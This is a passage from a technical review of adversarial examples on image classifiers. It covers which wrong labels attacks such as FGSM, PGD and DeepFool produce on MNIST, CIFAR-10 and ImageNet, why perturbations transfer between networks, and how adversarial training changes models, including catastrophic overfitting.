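On ImageNet, the perturbation needed to reach a random class is two to three times as long as the one needed to reach the runner-up. Reaching the least likely class requires a perturbation only 6% to 39% longer than reaching a random one. The classes that are easier to reach are therefore mostly those near the top of the network's ranking.

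An iterative form of FGSM gave the same order on the small networks. On the CIFAR-10 network, it needed a perturbation with a max norm of 0.013 to reach the runner-up class, 0.023 to reach a random class and 0.033 to reach the least likely one. The three ImageNet networks showed little difference between targets. The search probably hid the difference, because its smallest ε was 0.01 and every average was between 0.010 and 0.015.

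The study also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack without a target on eight small networks. On all eight, the average perturbation was within 5% of the average when the attack targeted the runner-up, so letting it choose any class hardly reduced the perturbation. This suggests that the runner-up usually has the closest boundary, or nearly the closest, in these networks. The comparison is rough, because the untargeted attacks covered 100 images and the targeted ones 500.

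These results concern the classes that a network scores highly, which need not be the ones that a person would call similar.

### Pairs of digits

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, tried to alter MNIST digits so that a network would classify them as each of the other digits. Their attack uses the gradient of each of the network's outputs rather than the gradient of the loss. It looks for two pixels that together would raise the target's output and lower the sum of the others, and turns both fully white. It repeats this until the network gives the target label or 14.5% of the pixels have changed. Across 270,000 attempts, it reached the target 97.1% of the time, and a successful attack changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average.

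The digits 1 and 7 were easy to change into other digits but very hard to produce from them. The opposite was true of 0 and 8. The digit 9 was easy in both directions, and 2 was hard to change into other digits. Similarity can't explain why direction mattered, because two digits are equally similar whichever one is the starting point.

The amount of ink in each digit is a simpler explanation. MNIST digits are white on black, and this attack can only add white. A 1 or a 7 contains little ink, so adding white easily turns it into another digit but rarely turns another digit into a 1 or a 7. Consistent with this, Carlini and Wagner found that their MNIST network labelled an entirely black image "1" and an entirely white one "8".

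Papernot and colleagues also tried an attack that only removes ink. If the explanation is right, 1 and 7 should become easy targets. They report an overall success rate of 64.7%, but not the results for each pair.

FGSM can darken pixels as well as brighten them, but most MNIST pixels are already black, and clipping keeps them from going any darker. FGSM therefore also tends to add more ink than it removes. This may be one reason "8" was such a common wrong label in the FGSM counts for MNIST.

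Papernot and colleagues explain this differently. In the harder pairs, the attack had to change more pixels before the digit lost its original label, but then needed about the same number of further changes to reach the target. They linked this to the network's greater confidence in some digits. Both explanations could be true, since a digit with a lot of ink may also be one that the network recognises confidently.

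They also found a way to predict which class pairs would be hard to attack. At the start of an attack, they counted the pixel pairs that would help reach the target, and defined an "adversarial distance" that increases as this count falls. Averaged over 1,000 digits, the distance followed roughly the same pattern across the 90 class pairs as the difficulty of the actual attacks. The distance depends only on the network's gradients, so it can differ from how alike two digits look.

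The altered digits didn't usually look like their targets. In a survey, people still identified about 90% of the digits correctly when the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels.

### Pairs of CIFAR-10 classes

On CIFAR-10, the easiest pairs more often match what a person would expect. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a single pixel of each image, using differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients. The search starts with 400 candidate changes, each a position and a colour. It combines them into new candidates and keeps those that raise the target class's probability more than the old ones did.

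They tried to push each of 500 images into each of the nine wrong classes on three convolutional networks. Cats were much easier to turn into dogs than into cars. Class A usually became class B about as often as B became A. This symmetry would be expected if the counts depended on the distance between classes, but not if one label absorbed errors from many classes.

There were exceptions. One network often changed ships into other classes but rarely did the reverse. None of the exceptions appeared in all three networks, so they probably came from the individual networks rather than from the images.

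Those images came from a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise and other alterations. On the original images, Su and colleagues found that ships often became aeroplanes but aeroplanes rarely became ships. That test used 300 images, and only 3.6% to 6% of the attempts succeeded, or between one and two successes per pair of classes. An untargeted test produced similarly few successes. These counts are too small to establish an asymmetry for most pairs.

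Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, repeated the search with five pixels and no target. The attack again readily made all three networks classify cats as dogs. Su and colleagues called the counts of how often each class became another an "indirect distance map". This assumes that an untargeted attack moves an image toward the closest class, so the counts can't also be evidence for that assumption.

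They suggested that an attacker could use the map to find an easier route to a difficult target. If aeroplanes rarely become trucks, for example, the attacker could turn an aeroplane into a ship and then the ship into a truck. But the map records what happens to real photographs of ships. After the first attack, the image is still almost entirely a photograph of an aeroplane, so the count for ships may not apply to it.

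The one-pixel attack changed its pixel by about half the full range on average, while FGSM changes every pixel by a small amount. A class whose score responds strongly to a few pixels could therefore be close under the one-pixel attack but far away under FGSM.

Another attack outside the FGSM family gave a similar result. *One-Index Vector Quantization Based Adversarial Attack on Image Classification* (2024) uses a compressed image format that replaces each small block with an entry from a fixed list, and changes one of those entries. Classes with similar outlines were the easiest to swap, while cats were rarely misclassified as cars.

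*IB-RAR* (Xu, Perin and Picek, 2023), a paper on a training method, lists the four most common wrong labels for each CIFAR-10 class, based on 1,000 attacked images per class. It doesn't name the attack used for these counts, though its experiments use untargeted attacks. For seven pairs of classes, the table compares how often each class was mislabelled as the other.

| Pair | First became second | Second became first |
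|---|---|---|
| Car and truck | 681 | 427 |
| Cat and dog | 415 | 299 |
| Ship and plane | 280 | 247 |
| Deer and bird | 285 | 260 |
| Horse and deer | 335 | 147 |
| Plane and bird | 352 | 120 |
| Frog and cat | 411 | 134 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that similar classes share features, which makes small perturbations between them easier to find. The counts for cars and trucks support this, as do the counts for cats and dogs. The cat and dog counts also resemble Hou and colleagues' PGD results.

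Errors also stayed within the broader groups, animals and vehicles, more often than if they had been spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. At least 4,788 of the 6,000 animals (80%) were misclassified as another animal, compared with 56% for an even spread. At least 61% of the vehicles were misclassified as another vehicle, compared with 33% for an even spread.

But some wrong labels were also more common than others. At least 1,461 of the 10,000 images were misclassified as birds, including 352 planes. Frogs were misclassified as cats three times as often as cats were misclassified as frogs.

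A class could also have several neighbours. Cat images were misclassified as dogs, deer, birds and frogs at least 134 times each, which fits the mix of nearby classes that Paiton and colleagues found around CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Breeds, birds and lizards

ImageNet allows a more detailed test because many of its 1,000 classes are closely related. The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. For each of their 289,244 transferred cases, Ozbulak and colleagues used this hierarchy to check whether the wrong label belonged to the same group as the true one. All the cases were made from photographs that their seven networks had classified correctly.

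Many misclassified images from a large group will stay in that group by chance. For an image of a dog, 129 of the 999 wrong labels are other canine classes, so 12.9% of dog images would stay in the group if all wrong labels were equally likely. The table compares the observed shares with this chance rate.

| Group | Classes in the group | Wrong label in the same group | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
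| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Saurians (lizards) | 11 | 43.5% | 1.0% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% |
| Garments | 24 | 23.4% | 2.3% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Canines have the highest share, but it is only 6.6 times the even-spread rate. For lizards, the share is about 43 times that rate.

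An even spread is a weak comparison, however, because some labels could attract errors from every kind of image. "Dog" labels did not do this. Of the 119,957 cases that began with a man-made object, 89.3% ended with another man-made object, so at most 10.7% could have ended with a dog, which is less than an even spread would give. Dog labels could still attract errors from other mammals.

The two attacks gave similar results. The shares for canines, birds and lizards under PGD were within four percentage points of those under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Ozbulak and colleagues report the same tendency on all seven networks, including two vision transformers.

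The paper's headline figure has a small inconsistency. The text reports that 215,717 wrong labels, or about 71%, were among the classes that the fooled network had ranked in its top five for the clean photograph. But 215,717 is 74.6% of 289,244, while the tables give 71.1%.

These experiments show more about where perturbed photographs end up than how easily they get there. A rough measure of ease is the number of successful cases per photograph. Canines had 21, birds 12 and the whole collection 15, so dog photographs were easier than most to push into another class. But beverages had 31, although their group contains only four classes and only 13.5% of its images stayed within the group. Having many similar classes therefore isn't the only thing that makes a photograph easy to push into another class.

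Unlike basic FGSM, each attack aimed at a chosen wrong class on one network. Ozbulak and colleagues then recorded the label that a second network gave the perturbed image. They counted an attack as an untargeted success if that label was neither the true class nor the target. These wrong labels were therefore side effects of large perturbations meant to produce the target class.

### How far the wrong labels stray

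In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) compared FGSM directly with other attacks on ImageNet. They attacked 10,000 correctly classified photographs on four convolutional networks, limiting FGSM and PGD to a change of 10 per pixel on the 0–255 scale.

They first measured how far each attack pushed the original label down the network's ranking. The table gives their summary score, which is higher when an attack pushes more original labels further down.

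| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Iterative FGSM toward the least likely class | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| DeepFool | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DeepFool scores low because it stops just after crossing a boundary. The old and new labels are nearly tied there, so the old label is normally still second. FGSM takes a step of the full allowed size, which can carry an image well past the first boundary.

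Mopuri and colleagues found that, on networks with 1,000 classes, DeepFool almost always swapped the network's first and second choices. The boundary it reached was therefore usually the one between those two classes. This is good evidence that the second choice is usually the closest class, but not proof, because DeepFool searches for a nearby boundary and may miss the nearest one.

Next, they measured how different the old and new labels were in meaning, using Wu–Palmer similarity. If two classes lie a and b levels below the top of WordNet, and the most specific category that contains both lies c levels down, their similarity is

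2c / (a + b)

Suppose "cat", "dog" and "truck" are all ten levels down. If cat and dog meet at level eight, their similarity is 0.8. If cat and truck meet at level three, theirs is 0.3.

Mopuri and colleagues counted the photographs whose old and new labels had a similarity below 0.7. About 95% of all pairs of ImageNet classes fall below this threshold, so a wrong label chosen at random would nearly always count as dissimilar.

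DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack produced the fewest dissimilar labels. FGSM and PGD produced more, and the iterative attack toward the least likely class produced more still. Universal perturbations produced the most, because they sent many classes to a few dominant labels.

FGSM changed fewer labels than some of the other attacks, but it more often produced a dissimilar label. An unchanged label can't count as dissimilar, so the gap must be even wider among the photographs that each attack fooled.

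The nearest-class hypothesis therefore describes DeepFool better than FGSM, because an attack that makes the smallest change it can tends to produce a similar class. FGSM's fixed step can move an image past the nearest class into others, and because the step combines several directions, it may not point toward the nearest class at all.

Even so, FGSM's labels were far from random. In a separate test on GoogLeNet with 800 photographs of dogs from 117 breeds, the attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image, including FGSM, often changed the label from one breed to another.

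### Which kind of similarity?

WordNet groups things by meaning, and classes that are close in meaning can look different. In Ozbulak and colleagues' results, only 1.6% of mechanisms were relabelled as other mechanisms, but 63.8% received a label that was among the network's top five for the clean photograph. The networks evidently did have preferred alternatives for a mechanism, almost always outside its group. Across all the groups, the top-five share ranged only from 60% to 80%, so the network's ranking predicted the new label much more consistently than the WordNet hierarchy did.

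Mopuri and colleagues give examples of classes that differ in meaning but look alike. When attacked with DeepFool, GoogLeNet confused brain coral with jackfruit, which both have a bumpy surface. The wrong label had ranked second on the clean photograph. Backgrounds matter too. Eggnog usually appears in a bowl, and the network confused it with "mixing bowl".

The measure of visual similarity was the cosine of the angle between two classes' weight vectors in the network's last layer. For eggnog and mixing bowl it is 0.25, which is high, since 95% of pairs score below 0.1. The four networks largely agreed on these values.

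This measure comes from the network, so it isn't an independent test of whether classes that look alike to people are easier to confuse. It also has little direct effect on the distance to a boundary. If two weight vectors have the same length, a cosine of 0.25 makes the difference between them only 13% shorter than if they were at right angles. The eggnog class is probably close because photographs of mixing bowls give it a high logit, which makes the margin small.

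Human judgements of similarity would be a better test. Mopuri and colleagues considered them too hard to collect for 1,000 classes, which form 499,500 pairs. CIFAR-10 has only 45 pairs, so a researcher could easily ask people to rate them all and compare the ratings with FGSM's wrong labels.

Results on aerial photographs suggest that the wrong label an image gets depends on both the similarity between classes and the individual network. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an attack that adds artificial fog. Under this attack, every network tested mostly labelled chaparral, a kind of scrubland, as forest. But each network also tended towards its own wrong label, such as "golf course" for ResNet50 and "river" for DenseNet201.

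*Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) found much the same with artificial clouds. VGG16 tended to misclassify images as "intersection" and DenseNet121 as "sparse residential", although some images went to classes with a similar layout. Pairs of classes that are confused across networks are better evidence that similarity matters, because a quirk of one network can't explain them.

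Some classes are hard to reach from almost any image, whether or not the image's own class is similar. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP, a network that matches images to text, to make universal perturbations aimed at a chosen class. The table shows how often these perturbations produced the target label on CIFAR-100 for two convolutional networks and two vision transformers.

| Target class | ResNet | VGG | ViT | Swin |
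|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 95.3% | 90.9% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Cup | 65.3% | 75.8% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| Motorcycle | 82.4% | 87.1% | 90.2% | 92.5% |
| Road | 14.6% | 26.5% | 93.1% | 87.1% |
| Tiger | 87.0% | 80.5% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

The paper attributes the low scores for "road" to features such as colour, which a small perturbation can't easily imitate. The attack also had success rates of only 15.5% to 25.6% on three other convolutional networks. But it succeeded on both transformers, so the class alone can't explain the difficulty.

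## Why do different models often give the same wrong label?

An adversarial example made on one model often fools another, which researchers call transfer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, an ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 87.9% of the examples made against just one of its members.

The linear hypothesis easily explains transfer. A small step raises a second model's loss if it has a positive dot product with that model's gradient. But a positive dot product doesn't determine which label the second model gives. The step could lower the true class's logit in both models and leave a different wrong class with the highest logit in each.

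Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that models often agree on the wrong label because networks trained on the same data all resemble the linear classifier that those data would produce. That classifier's weights should be similar when it is trained on different subsets of the training set. The networks would then have roughly the same difference vectors w_j − w_y, so a step computed on one would move the input to the same class on the others.

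### Agreement on MNIST

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this explanation by making adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and giving them to two shallow models, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The table shows how often each shallow model gave the same wrong label as the maxout network.

| Model | All examples that fooled the maxout network | Only examples that fooled both models |
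|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

A model that classifies an image correctly can't match another model's wrong label, so the first column partly measures how hard each model is to fool. Dividing the first column by the second shows that the softmax classifier erred on about 65% of these images and the RBF network on only about 29%. The second column corrects for this difference by counting only the images that both models got wrong. However, this excludes the images that the other model classified correctly, and the two models may be least alike on those.

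FGSM's wrong labels on MNIST are very unevenly distributed. If two models picked labels independently, with the frequencies that *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* counted for each digit, they would agree between 23% and 42% of the time, compared with 11% if all nine wrong labels were equally likely. The softmax figure is far above that range, which is good evidence that most of the maxout network's errors follow a linear pattern. The RBF figure is much closer to the range.

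The RBF network is also a poor example of a nonlinear model here. It matched the softmax classifier's label 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that it has a strong linear component. Its design makes this likely, because if all its templates measure distance in the same way, the squared terms cancel when two classes are compared. The boundaries between classes are then flat, even though the network's confidence is strongly curved. They also noted that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the errors that models share.

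### A thousand classes

A linear classifier already does well on MNIST, so it is unsurprising if deep networks resemble one there. But networks also share wrong labels on ImageNet. Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, 2016) took 100 photographs that five ImageNet networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) all classified correctly, and used VGG-16 to make untargeted FGSM examples from them. When two networks both misclassified an image, they gave it the same wrong label in 13% to 43% of cases, depending on the pair. If wrong labels were spread evenly across the classes, they would match in 0.1% of cases.

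A few popular labels can't account for this agreement. Under an iterative attack in the same study, the most common wrong label was "jigsaw puzzle", at 15% for VGG-16 and 12% for ResNet-50. The two networks agreed on 23% of the images, but would have agreed on at most about 4% if they had picked labels independently with the reported frequencies.

The networks could still agree on a wrong label without resembling a single linear classifier. If two networks rank the same class second on the clean photograph, any perturbation that lowers the true class's logit enough may make the second-ranked class first in both. Ozbulak and colleagues' ImageNet results fit this explanation, since most of the wrong labels were among the fooled network's top choices for the clean photograph.

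Targeted attacks are a harder test because the attacker can choose a class that no network ranks highly. Liu and colleagues chose targets far in meaning from the true class. Their iterative attack produced the target label on every image for the network under attack, but the other networks gave that label only 0% to 4% of the time. One-step targeted attacks reached the target on only about 1% of images, even on the network that supplied the gradient, so they can't be used as a test here.

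If all the networks closely resembled one linear classifier, the target labels should have transferred too. A partial resemblance would explain both results. Suppose two networks give a photograph the logits 9 for cat, 8 for dog and 1 for truck. An attack aimed at "truck" lowers the first network's cat logit by 4 and raises its truck logit by 8. The logits become 5, 8 and 9, so the label changes to "truck". If the same perturbation has half the effect on the second network, its logits become 7, 8 and 5, and its label changes to "dog", which is wrong but is not the attack's target.

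Liu and colleagues' gradient measurements support the same conclusion. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was only 0.01 to 0.04, so the gradients were almost at right angles. If both networks were linear, with gradients of equal length, and the cosine were 0.02, a step along one network's gradient would change the other's score 2% as fast as a step of the same length along the other's own gradient. That cosine is small, but it is still several times larger than the value for two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions, which is typically about 0.003.

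A small overlap can still matter if the perturbation is large. An iterative attack fooled each network every time with a typical change of 1.2 to 1.6 per pixel on the 0–255 scale, but the other networks still classified at least 84% of those images correctly. FGSM perturbations of about 23 per pixel cut the other networks' accuracy to between 8% and 46%. With random noise of the same size, their accuracy was between 67% and 86%.

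Target labels transferred much better when an attack was optimised against several networks at once. When Liu and colleagues optimised a perturbation against four networks, a fifth gave the target label for 11% to 46% of the images. When they made perturbations of similar size on only one network, other networks gave the target label for at most 5%. Some directions therefore lead to the same class on many networks, but an attack on one network mostly finds directions that work only on that network.

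### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many directions two models share by looking for perturbations at right angles to one another that each raise the loss enough to change the label. If the loss is linear and a step along the gradient raises it *k* times as much as necessary, there are *k*² such perturbations of the same length as that step, up to the number of input features. For example, there are 25 if the step raises the loss five times as much as necessary.

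*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* reports that, on average, 44 directions per image fooled a fully connected MNIST network, and 25 of them also fooled a deeper network. The perturbations had a Euclidean length of 5, a typical change of 0.18 per pixel. Random combinations of an image's directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions, with 15 fooling the first and only about two of those also fooling the second.

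Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart two models' decision boundaries are. Starting from an MNIST digit and moving in an adversarial direction, they reached the first network's boundary at an average distance of 1.64, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 nearer or further. A perturbation of length 5 usually crosses both. The boundaries were also close together in random directions and in directions toward digits of other classes. These distances only show where each network stops giving the correct label, so they explain transfer better than they explain agreement on the wrong label.

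One experiment used a direction computed from the data alone, the difference between the average MNIST 3 and the average 7. Moving images of the two digits a distance of 4 along this direction lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 39% on a linear model and from 99.3% to 43% on a fully connected deep network, but only from 99.9% to 76% on a convolutional one. A version with all ten digits instead changed every pixel by 0.3 according to the sign of the difference between the true class's average and another class's, which is the gradient sign step for a nearest-centroid classifier. Accuracy fell to 2% on a linear model and 66% on a convolutional network. The direction between class averages is therefore part of what models share, but a smaller part for convolutional networks.

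Models trained on the same data don't have to share their weaknesses, though. Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels in each digit, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear model can't use this pattern, because neither pixel predicts the class on its own, but a quadratic model can, by multiplying their values. Before the change, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two models. Afterwards, small perturbations still fooled each model but no longer transferred.

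### Fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that different models make the same mistakes because they learn the same fragile patterns. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value correlates with the label, and also robust if that correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation. A feature that is useful but not robust is called "non-robust", or fragile. It helps a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label by making a change too small for a person to notice.

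To show that such features exist, they perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a network gave it a randomly chosen label, then relabeled the image to match. An image labeled "cat" might still look like a dog to a person. A new network trained only on these images scored 63.3% on ordinary test images with their correct labels, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. When every class had a fixed replacement label, so that relying on the visible content would give the wrong answer, the score was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help identify real members of the target class.

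Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the version of the dataset with fixed labels, which they had made using a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from this dataset. We would expect this if the models share fragile features, although five architectures is a small sample.

The linear and fragile-features accounts overlap, because a pixel that correlates weakly with the class is a fragile feature in a linear model. But they make different predictions about the wrong label. If networks share a linear classifier, a softmax classifier trained on the same images should give the same wrong labels that deep networks agree on. If they share fragile features, a second network should give the label whose patterns the perturbation contains, even if a linear model can't detect them.

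A tilted boundary can make a linear model fail even when no useful feature is involved. If the tilt comes from the random starting weights, another model's boundary may tilt the opposite way, so there is no reason to expect the perturbation to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples don't come from fragile features. They cite perturbations that another researcher, Nakkiran, designed not to transfer. A network trained on images with these perturbations did not learn to classify ordinary images.

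### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, distinguished cases where a second model gives the same wrong label as the first from cases where it gives a different wrong label. They used one-step and iterative attacks on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes. Same mistakes were generally more common than different ones, and were more frequent when the models' boundaries were closer together. Different mistakes still occurred between networks with the same architecture and starting weights, and larger perturbations didn't reduce their share.

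For example, they used PGD to push images toward random classes on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, then gave the images to a VGG-16. Of the 676 images that fooled both networks, 426 (63%) received the same wrong label from both. When they attacked the ResNet-18 together with a third network, 842 of 1,058 (80%) received the same wrong label. This matches Liu and colleagues' result with several networks.

Waseda and colleagues also made two networks disagree on purpose. They optimised one small perturbation per image so that the ResNet-18 would give one random label and the VGG-16 another, and both networks gave their intended labels on 95.4% of CIFAR-10 images. They then trained new networks on the perturbed images, using either the labels chosen for the ResNet-18 or those chosen for the VGG-16. Three of the four new networks scored between 51% and 71% on ordinary test images, so the perturbations contained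 useful patterns from both classes. The fourth scored 10.2%, no better than guessing.

They explain different mistakes by the weight each model gives to each pattern, and prove that linearity alone doesn't make two models respond alike. In their example, there are two classes, and each of 1,000 features leans slightly toward the correct one. Classifier A gives more weight to the later features and classifier B to the earlier ones, and both are more than 99% accurate. If each feature leans by 0.11 standard deviations and an attacker reverses the first 500, A is still right about 93% of the time, but B only about 7%.

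Similarity between classes also affects which wrong labels networks give when they disagree. On photographs of 100 classes of aircraft, one-step untargeted attacks often made two networks give the same wrong label. When the networks disagreed, their labels tended to be aircraft from the same manufacturer.

### Which similarities between models matter?

Recent work supports the view that two linear networks can have quite different weaknesses. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that must represent more classes than they have internal dimensions. The classes' directions then overlap, so changing the evidence for one class also changes the scores of others. In their main networks, which are exactly linear, PGD found nearly the best Euclidean step from one class to another (cosine 0.92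 to 0.97). Transfer between networks ranged from 5% to 98% in these synthetic tests, and rose as the networks' arrangements of the classes became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues present this as a complement to the fragile-features account, since similar data lead networks to similar arrangements.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out that if two networks compute the same function, any perturbation of the input harms both equally, even if their internal representations differ. Comparing internal activations may therefore be of limited use for predicting transfer. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared the activations of many convolutional networks and found similarity scores only from 0.32 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. A decision tree predicted transfer rates with over 90% accuracy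 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and for attacks that don't use the network's gradients, but the results varied between subsets of the data.

Which similarities between models matter also depends on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that a shared architecture mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. When detectors choose only between "real" and "fake", any two fooled by the same input must give the same wrong label, so such results are evidence about whether attacks transfer, not about which wrong class a model chooses.

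*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the parts of the input to which image classifiers are most sensitive under attack. The similarity was near zero between ordinary classifiers, which fits the nearly perpendicular gradients that Liu and colleagues measured. It was consistently positive between adversarially trained classifiers, and PGD examples transferred much better between them than between ordinary ones. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) found that other networks are also much more likely to give an adversarial example its target label if it was made on a network trained to resist small perturbations. The features of these slightly robust networks overlapped with those of every ordinary network tested, while no ordinary network's features overlapped substantially with those of all the others.

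## What changes when a network is trained against the step?

Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples made against its current weights. It tests both hypotheses. If networks fail because many small changes add up along a nearly constant slope, adversarial training should make that slope shallower relative to the margin. If attacked images are misclassified as the nearest class, the remaining errors should mostly be confusions between similar classes.

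### The 2014 result

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to minimise

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" set α, the weight on the clean-image loss, to 0.5, so each clean image counted as much as its FGSM version. The perturbations change as the weights change, but the sign function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation treats each perturbation as fixed. The weight update therefore doesn't account for how it will change the perturbations.

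On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this training cut a maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also slightly reduced the error on clean digits, which averaged 0.78% over five runs, compared with 1.14% for a network of the same size without adversarial training. When the trained network did misclassify an FGSM example, its confidence was still high, averaging 81.4%.

One error rate in the paper suggests that the trained network was not very linear. The network misclassified 19.6% of the FGSM examples made on the original network, a slightly higher rate than for examples made from its own gradient. If its loss were linear inside the box, no perturbation of that size could raise the loss more than a step along the sign of its own gradient. So its gradient sometimes didn't give the most damaging perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues didn't report how the network performed against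 an iterative attack.

### What training does to a linear model

Logistic regression shows exactly what the training changes. Let the label y be +1 or −1, so that the margin is y(w·x + b) and the loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). The most damaging perturbation is −ε · y · sign(w), which lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. Training on attacked inputs alone therefore minimises the average of

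log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

The 2014 paper prints the exponent as y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b). This is correct for the class labelled +1, but for the other class it adds ε‖w‖₁ to the margin instead of subtracting it.

In the earlier example with 784 weights of ±0.05 and ε = 0.25, the subtracted amount is 9.8. A digit with a clean margin of 4.9 then counts as if its margin were −4.9, and its loss is 4.91 instead of 0.007. Making all the weights larger doesn't help, because it increases the margin and the subtracted amount in the same proportion. The loss can approach zero only if the digit's tolerance, its clean score divided by ‖w‖₁, is greater than ε. Here the tolerance is only 0.125, so the weights have to change to give a high score with a smaller ‖w‖₁.

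Training with the same formula corrects a tilted boundary, because the tilt raises the adversarial loss. The earlier scores x₁ and x₁ + 100x₂ agree on every real image, but with ε = 0.1 and a clean margin of 1, the adversarial loss is 0.34 for the first and 9.1 for the second.

Weight decay that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss resembles adversarial training but is harsher, because its penalty remains even when the margin is comfortably larger than ε‖w‖₁ and the adversarial penalty has faded. With several classes, weight decay also penalises every class's weights as if one perturbation could exploit them all at once. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25, but even a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left the training error above 5%.

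Unlike a linear model, which has the same slope everywhere, a deep network can be flat around each training image and still give different images different scores, if it bends in the gaps between the images. But the bends have to lie outside the box of allowed changes around each image, and FGSM training doesn't check where they are.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks against several versions of FGSM with ε = 8/255. Some versions started the attack at a random point in the box instead of at the image. They then attacked each trained network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

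| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

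Wong and colleagues called the failures catastrophic overfitting, because accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. On MNIST, FGSM training with a random start gave 88.8% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3, compared with 89.9% for PGD training.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a collapse on CIFAR-10. Until about epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the average loss under PGD was at most 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single step found nearly the worst point in the box. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so gradients inside the box became almost perpendicular to each other.

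The collapse can be broken into steps:

1. At first, the loss is nearly straight across the box. The sign step lands close to the worst point, and lowering the loss there lowers it throughout the box.
2. Training measures the loss only at the two ends of the step. A surface that rises and then falls again before the far end does as well by this measure as a flat one.
3. Once the surface bends this way, the step lands on an input that the network already classifies easily. The network is then training on what amounts to clean data.
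4. PGD takes smaller steps, so it can stop on the hump that FGSM jumps over.

Suppose an image has a margin of 2. As ε grows, the margin falls by 1.5 for each 1/255 until it reaches −1 at ε = 2/255, then rises by 1 for each 1/255 and reaches 5 at ε = 8/255. The full step of 8/255 keeps the predicted label correct and lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.007, but a step a quarter of that size changes the predicted label.

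In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a network trained with ε = 8/255. After the collapse, the network resisted FGSM at ε = 6/255 but failed at 2/255. When they moved the images in the opposite direction, it resisted at 2/255 but failed at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training with a large, fixed step.

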